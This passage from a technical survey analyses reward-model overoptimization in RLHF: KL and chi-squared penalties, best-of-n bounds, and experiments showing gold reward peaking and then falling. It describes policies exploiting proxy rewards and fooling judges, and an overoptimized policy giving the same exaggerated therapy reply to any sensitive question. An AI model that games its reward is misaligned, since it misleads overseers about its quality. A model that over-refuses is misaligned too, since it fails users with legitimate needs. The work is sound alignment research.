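Outside the training data, the developer has no labels to check the noise level, so the posterior mean mostly reflects the prior. A prior under which unfamiliar responses are probably mediocre has much the same effect as a KL limit. It may work better, because KL also rises when a policy makes a familiar response more common. Raising a response's probability from 50% to 100% uses 0.69 nats of the KL budget, even if labellers have judged that response a thousand times.

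A risk-averse developer has a separate reason to stay near a policy of known quality, even with a perfectly calibrated posterior. One flaw in a reward model can affect every user of the trained model, so its errors don't average out across users the way independent errors would.

These are reasons to penalize uncertainty about the proxy. None of them singles out KL as the right penalty.

### A penalty set by the proxy's correlation

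Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from a single measure of proxy quality, the correlation r between proxy and gold reward under the initial policy. Let G(π) and P(π) be a policy's average gold and proxy reward, and let σ_G and σ_P be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the initial policy. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any r above zero and any policy π that never does anything π₀ gives zero probability:

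[G(π) − G(π₀)] / σ_G ≥ (1/r) × { [P(π) − P(π₀)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) × χ²(π ‖ π₀)] }

The χ² divergence is another measure of distance, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the optimized policy's responses. In tasks with many steps, the theorem applies it to the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. For a chatbot giving a single response, the occupancy measure is the distribution over responses.

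To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy, and define D as the proxy minus r times the gold reward. Under the initial policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to π can raise the average of D by at most this standard deviation, √(1 − r²), times √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

The three-response example has r = 0.50. The theorem guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.05 at λ = 2, 0.07 at λ = 1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.5. The actual gains are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.04. Of these three settings, λ = 1 has both the largest guaranteed gain and the highest gold reward.

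Maximizing the guarantee means maximizing proxy reward minus σ_P√(1 − r²) × √χ². When proxy reward is measured in standard deviations, the weight on √χ² is 0.87 at r = 0.5 and 0.44 at r = 0.9, so the better proxy needs about half the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy can't give a stronger guarantee, even though the guarantee includes a factor of 1/r. The guarantee is at most 0.27 × √χ² at r = 0.5 and 0.63 × √χ² at r = 0.9.

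Bakshi and Bose derive the policy with the best guarantee when only the spread of the error is known. The policy gives zero probability to responses that score below a cutoff and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The table applies their rule to normally distributed proxy scores and lists gains in standard deviations of gold reward.

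| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on √χ² | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| χ² of the policy with the best guarantee | 0.64 | 3.9 |
| KL of that policy (nats) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Guaranteed gain in gold reward | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gain if the error is independent normal noise | 0.39 | 1.36 |

The budget with the best guarantee therefore grows with proxy quality, from 0.4 to 1.4 nats. A developer who knows nothing more about the errors can use the correlation under the initial policy to decide how far to optimize, but that correlation doesn't determine K*. With independent normal noise and r = 0.5, gold reward never peaks, while the three-response example has almost the same correlation and peaks at about 0.32 nats. A proxy with r = 0.9 could still give its top score to a one-in-a-million disaster, which would hardly affect the correlation but would create a peak.

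### Why χ² and not KL

The theorem uses χ² because it assumes nothing about the error beyond its variance. Bakshi and Bose show that the worst case is then exactly the error's standard deviation times √χ², so no smaller bound holds. A bound in √KL also requires the error's tails to be no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The χ² divergence rises much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare response more likely. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely, each sample of that response counts as 6.9 in the average that defines KL and as 999 in the average that defines χ². The heavy-tailed policy with a KL of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000, so a limit on χ² would easily exclude it.

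Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four realistic environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commute times, so an unregularized policy blocks the highway on-ramps to keep the main road fast. The pandemic proxy omits the political consequences of some decisions, and the glucose proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The language-model test uses a larger reward model as the gold reward. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty.

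| Environment | Initial policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | as for actions | as for actions |

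Optimizing without a penalty did severe damage in every test, and every penalty prevented most of it. The evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker. In the language-model test, the difference was 0.13, while the standard deviation across runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ². In the pandemic simulator, penalizing only the states reached worked better with KL (−10.24) than with χ² (−10.68). In the glucose and pandemic tasks, penalizing the states the policy reaches, instead of only its choice at each step, mattered much more than the choice between χ² and KL.

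The comparison also doesn't test the formula for the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee's bound never rises above zero. A developer who followed the bound there would avoid harm but miss the improvement. The same paper also constructs tasks, for every r, in which maximizing the bound finds the policy with the highest true reward.

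### The best n for a given reward-model error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how large n should be when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the initial policy's responses. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π*, and measure how hard π* is to reach by its coverage C, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over π*'s responses. If π* picks evenly from the top 1% of responses, C is 100. With rewards between 0 and R, the shortfall of best-of-n in gold reward is at most a constant times

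R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

once n is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates. The two balance when n is roughly [R × C × log(R/ε)/ε]^(2/3).

If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the best n by about 4.6, which adds only about 1.5 nats of KL by the standard best-of-n formula. This theory therefore also predicts that the best KL budget grows with proxy quality, but slowly. Its constants are unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate the best n for a particular reward model.

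Huang and colleagues also prove that for some problems the shortfall grows at least as fast as ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, and that for some problems no choice of n brings it much below ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.01, that limit is about 0.05, while an ideal method could reach about 0.01, ignoring constants and coverage.

"Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" attributes overoptimization in best-of-n sampling to a conflict over n, which must be large to find better responses but small to protect against proxy error. Its alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, protects against proxy error with a separate χ² penalty. The best penalty coefficient is proportional to ε/√C, where ε is the proxy's error and C is the coverage coefficient, so at fixed coverage, halving the error halves the best coefficient. The number of samples then only has to be large enough, and adding more never weakens the guarantee. With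 a perfect proxy, the penalty would disappear, but computation would still limit n.

This is the clearest separation in the theory between the two reasons for stopping. They are easy to confuse in practice because the number of samples needed for the best guarantee grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a better proxy justifies both a weaker penalty and more computation.

In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and leveled off. Huang and colleagues note that InferenceTimePessimism's performance can also drop with more samples if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it never drops below that level.

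### Penalties for uncertain rewards

A KL penalty on the policy and a penalty for an unreliable proxy can look alike in the mathematics without having the same coefficient. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single proxy score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may shift that distribution towards lower rewards but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the adversary's coefficient equals λ, the worst-case reward is

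μ − σ²/(2λ).

With σ = 1, the deduction is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 0.1. Loosening the KL penalty on the policy therefore automatically increases the deduction for uncertain responses. As λ grows, the deduction vanishes and only the mean matters. For a finite set of reward models, the exact version of the formula approaches the lowest score in the set as λ goes to zero.

The derivation doesn't require the two coefficients to be equal. Hahami and colleagues say the coefficients play distinct roles and "need not coincide", but set them equal for simplicity. If a developer keeps them separate, a better proxy reduces σ² and therefore the deduction, but doesn't determine what the KL penalty on the policy should be. The result therefore only weakly supports the proxy-reliability rationale. It justifies lowering the scores of uncertain responses, but any KL penalty that remains after that needs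 another justification.

Bakshi and Bose derive a penalty and a point at which to stop optimizing. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each step it samples 256 action sequences around that policy's plan, scores them with a learned reward and carries out the first action of their weighted average. The standard version weights each sequence by exp(score/λ), the same reweighting as in language-model training. Lowering the temperature λ makes the planner favor high-scoring sequences more strongly.

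The rule compares the spread of the proxy's errors across the sampled plans with the spread of its scores. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, all the variation in the scores could be error, so no reweighting can guarantee a gain and the planner should not search. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from χ² weights at a temperature where λ × √χ² equals the spread of the errors. Once the rewards are on a common scale, a gain is guaranteed only if proxy and true return are positively correlated across the sampled plans.

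Their simulated robot experiments produced curves of several shapes. In two walking tasks, true return peaked at about 1.4 and 1.0 nats. With rewards learned from 500 synthetic comparisons, true return fell from the start in the drawer-opening and plate-sliding tasks, so the best budget was zero. In a window-opening task, it rose throughout the range tested.

When the rule used the true spread of the errors, it did not lose return at any of 2,042 test states. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations.

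In practice nobody knows the true spread, so Bakshi and Bose estimated it from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals. When they ranked the pairs by true return, the robot completed every run of the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's return on average. But it searched too little in the window task, where searching helps.

Human rankings were less dependable. When the researcher who had labelled the data for a drawer reward model also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the robot barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs the first researcher had called ties also brought success in all 10, but this kind of correction cannot reveal a mistake that the labeller and the reward model share.

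## Experiments with larger reward models and larger policies

In most of the theory, a better proxy allows a larger KL budget, but only experiments can show whether gold reward peaks at a higher KL. In 2022 Gao and colleagues tested this with proxies that differed a thousandfold in size. Their models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old, but later studies still use their design and compare results with theirs.

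The prompts were instructions of the kind OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an early assistant, and each initial policy was first trained on human-written demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion, the same size as the gold model. In the main comparison, the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were all trained on the same labels. Gao and colleagues left out two smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance. They optimized against each of the others using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty, and shifted all rewards so that the initial policy's average reward was zero.

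A riddle from the best-of-n runs, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the errors involved. Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored the correct answer, "A sponge", highest. Among 100, it preferred a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it preferred an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the average curve. The gold model also scored the wrong answer about potholes above the correct one, so its scores can be treated as the truth only within the experiment.

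### The fitted curves and their peaks

With d as the square root of KL, the formulas that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α describes the initial gain and β the later decline, with separate values for each optimizer. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. The reinforcement-learning formula has had no such test. They chose it after trying several on the data they had, and its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which can't be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but made the extrapolations much worse.

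Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), K* = α²/(4β²), peak gold reward = α²/(4β).

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), K* = exp(2α/β − 2), peak gold reward = βd*.

The values of α and β in this table are illustrations, not estimates from the experiment.

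| Optimizer | α | β | d* | K* (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.200 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.175 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 1.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |

In both pairs of rows, β falls by an eighth. That raises K* by 31% for best-of-n and doubles it for reinforcement learning, where K* depends exponentially on α/β. A small error in β therefore causes a large error in K* for reinforcement learning. If we know only that β is within 5% of 0.40, K* could be anywhere from 16 to 26 nats.

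Under this formula, the curve is flat near its peak, so the best KL budget can double without the developer losing much by keeping the old one. For example, improving the proxy from β = 0.40 to β = 0.35 raises the best budget from 20 to 41 nats. Staying at 20 nats gives a gold reward of 2.13, only 5% below the new peak. Using 41 nats with the worse proxy gives 1.65 instead of 1.79.

The two optimizers need very different amounts of additional computation to reach a later peak. Going from 6.3 to 8.2 nats with best-of-n means drawing about 9,500 samples per prompt instead of 1,400. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so going from 20 to 41 nats takes about 43% more steps. Few developers will draw enough samples to reach the best-of-n peak of a decent proxy, but it is easy to train past the peak by accident in reinforcement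 learning.

### What moved the peak and what did not

Under both optimizers, β decreased smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, so a lower β means a higher peak at a larger KL. In best-of-n, α also changed with proxy size, and K* increases only if α/β increases. More training data also improved the gold reward, but α and β varied less regularly with data size than with proxy size.

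This is what the proxy-reliability rationale predicts when only the proxy improves. Unstable training is unlikely to have caused the decline after the peak, because gold reward also rose and then fell with best-of-n, which does not train the policy.

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized the 1.2B and 6B policies against a 12-million-parameter proxy, then against a 3B proxy, and found similar results. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

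A 6B policy needs roughly five times as much computation per token as a 1.2B policy. If K* reflected the amount of computation required, it should have been smaller for the 6B policy, but it wasn't. The result therefore also supports the proxy-reliability explanation, though it rests on two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues list a fuller study of policy size as future work. It can't show that computation is irrelevant to a developer's choice of budget, because that choice depends on gold reward minus a penalty for computation, which the experiment did not measure.

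The KL penalty acted like early stopping. In those runs, which used a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy, a penalized policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL than an unpenalized one, but its gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all error.

This result doesn't favor either rationale. If anything, a developer who wanted to save computation would stop early, because a penalized run keeps using computation after its KL has levelled off. PPO itself also restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, which slows the growth of KL. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

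### Why the shape of the curve decides nothing

In terms of the KL divergence K, the best-of-n formula is α√K − βK, a square-root gain minus a linear loss. In the Gaussian model, an agent with a perfect proxy has a net gain of the same form, 1.41√K − 0.1K, when 0.1 per nat is deducted for computation. A curve of this shape can therefore arise without proxy error. The evidence for proxy error is that the loss appears in the measured gold reward, which includes no deduction for computation.

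In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that proxy reward grew roughly linearly with √KL. They explained that if a policy changes by a small amount ε, its reward changes in proportion to ε and its KL in proportion to ε². Almost any optimizer will show this relationship early on, whether its proxy is good or bad.

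The linear term is nearly as general. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that under exponential reweighting the gain in gold reward at small K is

A√K + BK + smaller terms, with A = √2 × Cov(gold, proxy)/σ(proxy).

B depends on the skew of the proxy scores and on whether responses with unusually high or low scores have above-average gold reward, all computed from the initial policy's responses. In the earlier three-response example, the first two terms are 0.30√K − 0.23K, which alone would peak at about 0.43 nats, while the true peak is at about 0.32 nats. The example includes no penalty for computation, but its formula has the same form as one that does.

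Choi and colleagues tested the forecast by reweighting existing texts that several people had rated. In their main comparisons, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the others' as the gold reward. Including B reduced the forecast error by 34% for summaries, 26% for translations and 6% for stories, although the improvement for stories could be due to chance. They tested only up to 0.1 nats of KL, which is less than the 0.19 that best-of-two uses. They warn that a negative B means the gain is slowing but doesn't predict a later fall. A developer can't use this method to find a peak at 10 or 20 nats from ratings of the initial policy's outputs.

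### Why a KL budget belongs to one optimizer

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to make it fall. This can happen if reinforcement learning changes the phrasing of answers in ways that don't affect reward. Suppose each answer has 20 equally likely phrasings that earn the same proxy and gold reward. Best-of-n breaks ties at random, so the phrasings stay equally likely. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may use only one of them, which adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, of KL without changing either reward. If gold reward peaks at 6 nats for best-of-n, a trained policy with the same mix of rewards would reach the same peak at 9 nats.

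Response length also matters, because the KL of a whole response is the sum of the average KLs at each token. A policy with an average KL of 0.1 nats per token reaches 10 nats after 100 tokens and 50 nats after 500. A KL budget from a summarization task may therefore be far too tight for long essays, even with the same optimizer.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends for a fixed optimization method but should not be used to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak.

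Human judgements from 2020 also support this. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n policies to be similar in quality when the policies had the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policies had moved further in KL.

Two optimizers can produce different gains at the same KL. Choi and colleagues trained a 3B model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used a second reward model as the gold standard. At an average of 0.04 nats, the trained model's gain in gold reward was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given. They estimated both gains by reweighting fixed sets of 32 responses per prompt, so the result is evidence only about small KLs.

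Policies matched on both KL and proxy reward may still differ in quality. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new training algorithm on summaries and dialogue. The trade-off between proxy reward and KL looked about the same for both, but GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the new algorithm's responses at every penalty coefficient tested. They used only 32 prompts per task and the uncertainty was wide, so this is weak evidence at best.

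Because KL is such an inconsistent measure across optimizers, we can learn little about why KL needs a limit from the difference in K* between PPO and best-of-n.

### Overoptimization with human judges

There is less evidence from human judgments, but it includes one comparison of proxies of different quality. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n on summaries with n up to 2,048, a KL of about 6.6 nats, and had labellers judge the results. They optimized three learned reward models and also ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts word sequences shared with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. The initial policy and the optimizer were the same throughout, so the human judgments fit the finding that better proxies peak later.

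This may be because ROUGE agreed with labellers less often on summaries from the optimized models. Its agreement fell from about 57% on the initial models' summaries to about 50%, which is chance level, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the optimized models' summaries. But ROUGE and a reward model differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show how much K* grows for a given improvement in proxy quality.

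A larger reward model can still be biased toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time. The 1.3B reward model scored it higher 64% of the time, and the 6.7B model 66%. A policy optimized against either model can still increase its reward by padding its summaries.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, looked for overoptimization without collecting new labels for every point. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against the models from one half and scored those policies with the models from the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out score fell behind. They tested seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found larger reward models more robust. When they trained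 each policy against a reward model of its own size, the small policies eventually scored poorly under the 52B reward model.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude. The reward models trained on the two halves of the data may have learned the same mistakes, which a held-out score would not reveal. 52B models wrote almost all the responses in that data, so text from a small policy differed from what the reward models were trained on even before optimization started.

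Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of Anthropic's policies from different points in training. The policies improved a great deal, but by less than the reward models predicted. These human comparisons confirm that the proxy overstates progress, but they don't establish that quality peaked.

In an earlier stage of the same project, overoptimization led many policies to give the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The policy's harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness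 and probably underoptimized for helpfulness. If so, its KL was too large for the harmlessness part of the proxy and too small for the helpfulness part.

### Larger judges since 2025

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward with open models. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO, used a 7B gold model and repeated most experiments with eight random seeds. In the first round of training, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. That is twenty times the 10 nats that OpenAI gave as typical in 2022, which is another reason not to apply a KL budget from one setting to another. Proxies with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold rewards than proxies with 70 million, though Wolf and colleagues compared how high the curves were, not where they peaked.

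*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the broadest recent study of reward-model and policy size. Its proxies are language models that read two stories and write down which is better. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The proxies had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the policies between 0.6 and 8 billion. A 32B gold model, trained on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes, labelled the proxies' training data and gave the policies Elo ratings.

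Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4B policy and verdict-only judges, the average gold rating of the five best snapshots was 1467 for a 4B judge, 1513 for an 8B judge and 1630 for a 14B judge. The gap between the 4B and 14B judges corresponds to winning about 72% of direct comparisons. But among the reasoning judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) had reported only modest gains from larger reward models.

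The runs with reasoning judges include a clear case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B judge's rating of its policy rose from 1808 to 1971, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Those gold ratings imply that the step-460 policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the step-320 policy. After their peaks, policies trained on verdict-only judges lost 60 points on average, compared with 130 for those trained on reasoning judges.

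This doesn't mean that verdict-only judges are more reliable, because the gold model also gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line. Human readers would probably tire of that quickly. If the gold model and the proxy reward the same flaws, gold reward will keep rising after true quality has started to fall, and the measured peak will come too late. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of run, the verdict-only stories won just 42 of 80 comparisons.

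Raychev and colleagues don't use their KL data to locate a best budget, because they can no longer reconstruct how some of it was processed. Loosening the KL constraint in training raised the peak gold rating over most of the range they tried, and the loosest setting did best. The study therefore supports larger judges, but gives little evidence about whether K* grows with judge size.

A judge's size is also only a rough guide to its reliability. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) measured how soon small policies learned to fool judges from three model families. Within a family, larger judges tended to take longer to fool. For example, a policy reached the lower of two thresholds about 25% sooner against a 1B OLMo-2 judge than against a 7B one. But among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the measure of hacking levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.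 At that size, a developer's choice of family matters more than the size trend alone would suggest.

### Do larger policies peak earlier?

Evidence for the claim that policy size hardly affects the peak is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports it. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and GPT-4o mini decided which criteria on a checklist each answer met. A panel of three stronger models then checked those decisions. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three policies.

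Raychev and colleagues' results look different, with the larger policies peaking earlier. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4B policy at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. However, these are training steps, and a larger policy's KL may grow more per step. In *GOPO* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models with other algorithms, the 4B and 8B models reached the same KL as the 1.7B model in about half as many steps.

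If that ratio holds here, step 320 for the 4B policy corresponds to step 640 for the 1.7B policy, which is after the recording ends, so the 4B policy may not have peaked at a smaller KL. Step 130 for the 8B policy corresponds to step 260, so the 8B policy probably did peak at a smaller KL. This is weak evidence against the 2022 result, because there is only one run per setting and the conversion comes from another algorithm. The conversion also isn't universal, since Gao and colleagues' 6B policy had moved less in KL than their 1.2B policy after the same number of steps.

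In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), policy size had no consistent effect. The experiments used a training objective that rewards varied output and has no penalty for leaving the initial policy. A 2.8B policy overoptimized severely at KLs where 1B and 6.9B policies did not. The 6.9B policy trained stably at a low learning rate but overoptimized at one ten times higher. If the learning rate can determine whether gold reward collapses, a difference between two policy sizes with only one run each may have more to do with training stability than with the proxy.

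## Preference data, label noise and the best KL budget

Training a proxy on more comparisons can improve it without making it larger. Gao and colleagues tried this with a 12-million-parameter proxy, and for best-of-n they tested every combination of proxy size and data size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them raised gold reward only a little. Above that threshold, more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization.

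The gain came from training on new comparisons rather than training for longer. Proxies trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons reached a validation loss of 0.684, only slightly better than the 0.686 they had after one pass, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold reward.

Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold, but they did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings, so it may be peculiar to their setup. They also found no clean law relating α and β to the number of comparisons, so it remains unclear how fast K* grows with data.

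### A selection problem with limited comparisons

In 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed such a law for gold reward, based on a simple selection problem. Imagine a large universe of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and chose the pairs without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The initial policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward. An optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL is at most K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

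σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first half uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under the optimized policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the initial policy. We apply this with f equal to t times the gold reward minus μ, that is, t(gold reward − μ), for some positive number t. Because gold rewards are normal under the initial policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The earlier Gaussian model gave the same gain for a perfect proxy.

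The second half bounds the policy's expected gold reward by what can be learned from M comparisons, regardless of KL. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is μ. The policy can't do better than someone who knows the exact gold reward of every compared response and picks the best suitable one. The highest of about 2pM normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

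The two limits meet when K = log(1 + 2pM). With p = 0.1, that happens at 4.8 nats for 600 comparisons and at 11.0 nats for 300,000, and the largest possible gain rises from 3.1σ to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the budget by about 6.2 nats, the logarithm of 500, and this increase hardly depends on p once pM is large. The budget itself does depend on p, a stylized measure of how far preference data carry over from one prompt to another. Developers can therefore use the formula to decide how much to raise a budget that already works, but not to choose the initial budget.

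### How firm the 6.2 nats are

An upper bound shows only what the data might support, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that achieves gains of this kind. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals their complete ranking. The optimized policy draws up to e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has only 774 responses. The policy's gain levels off near K = log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast as the upper limit, so the same 500-fold increase in data raises this K by 3.1 nats.

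The best-of-n analysis by Huang and colleagues gives even smaller increases. They don't express reward-model error in terms of M, but if it falls as 1/√M, a common statistical rate, the n with the best guarantee grows roughly as M^(1/3), which adds about 2.1 nats. They also prove a stronger guarantee for cases where no response is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the better policy than under the initial policy. In those cases, the best n grows only with the logarithm of M.

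| Theoretical result | Growth of the KL limit with M | Extra nats from 600 to 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues, upper bound | log M | 6.2 |
| Aouad and colleagues, achieved by construction | ½ log M | 3.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, general case | about ⅓ log M | 2.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, no response much rarer under the initial policy | log log M | 0.7 |

All four predict that more data supports a larger budget, but they differ on what happens when a developer exceeds it. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, drawing too many samples can lower gold reward. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the posterior mean of gold reward, the ideal score from the posterior-mean objection. A policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so a larger KL budget can never reduce gold reward, which levels off instead.

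Aouad and colleagues say that a KL budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but their theorem shows only that scarce data can make further optimization useless. Showing that it becomes harmful requires an additional argument. In their model, a developer with free computation could ignore the limit, but if each nat required even a little computation, the developer would have a reason to stop near it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't support the proxy-reliability rationale over the computation-cost rationale.

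### The experiment with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on real text. They used a 70B Llama-based reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The initial policy, a 4B Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total.

The researchers sampled 8,192 responses from the initial policy for each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats, and also reweighted the same responses exponentially by proxy reward. For each of ten data sizes M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any optimization strength. They fitted a + b × f(M) to these ten peaks, trying √log M, log M, √M and M as f.

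The peaks rose more and more slowly as the amount of data increased. With the 0.6B proxy, exact labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √M and M also fit much worse than √log M in the other settings. The difference between √log M and log M was smaller, as these six of the ten settings show.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimizer | R² for √log M | R² for log M | Adjusted p-value for the difference |
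|---|---|---|---|---|---|
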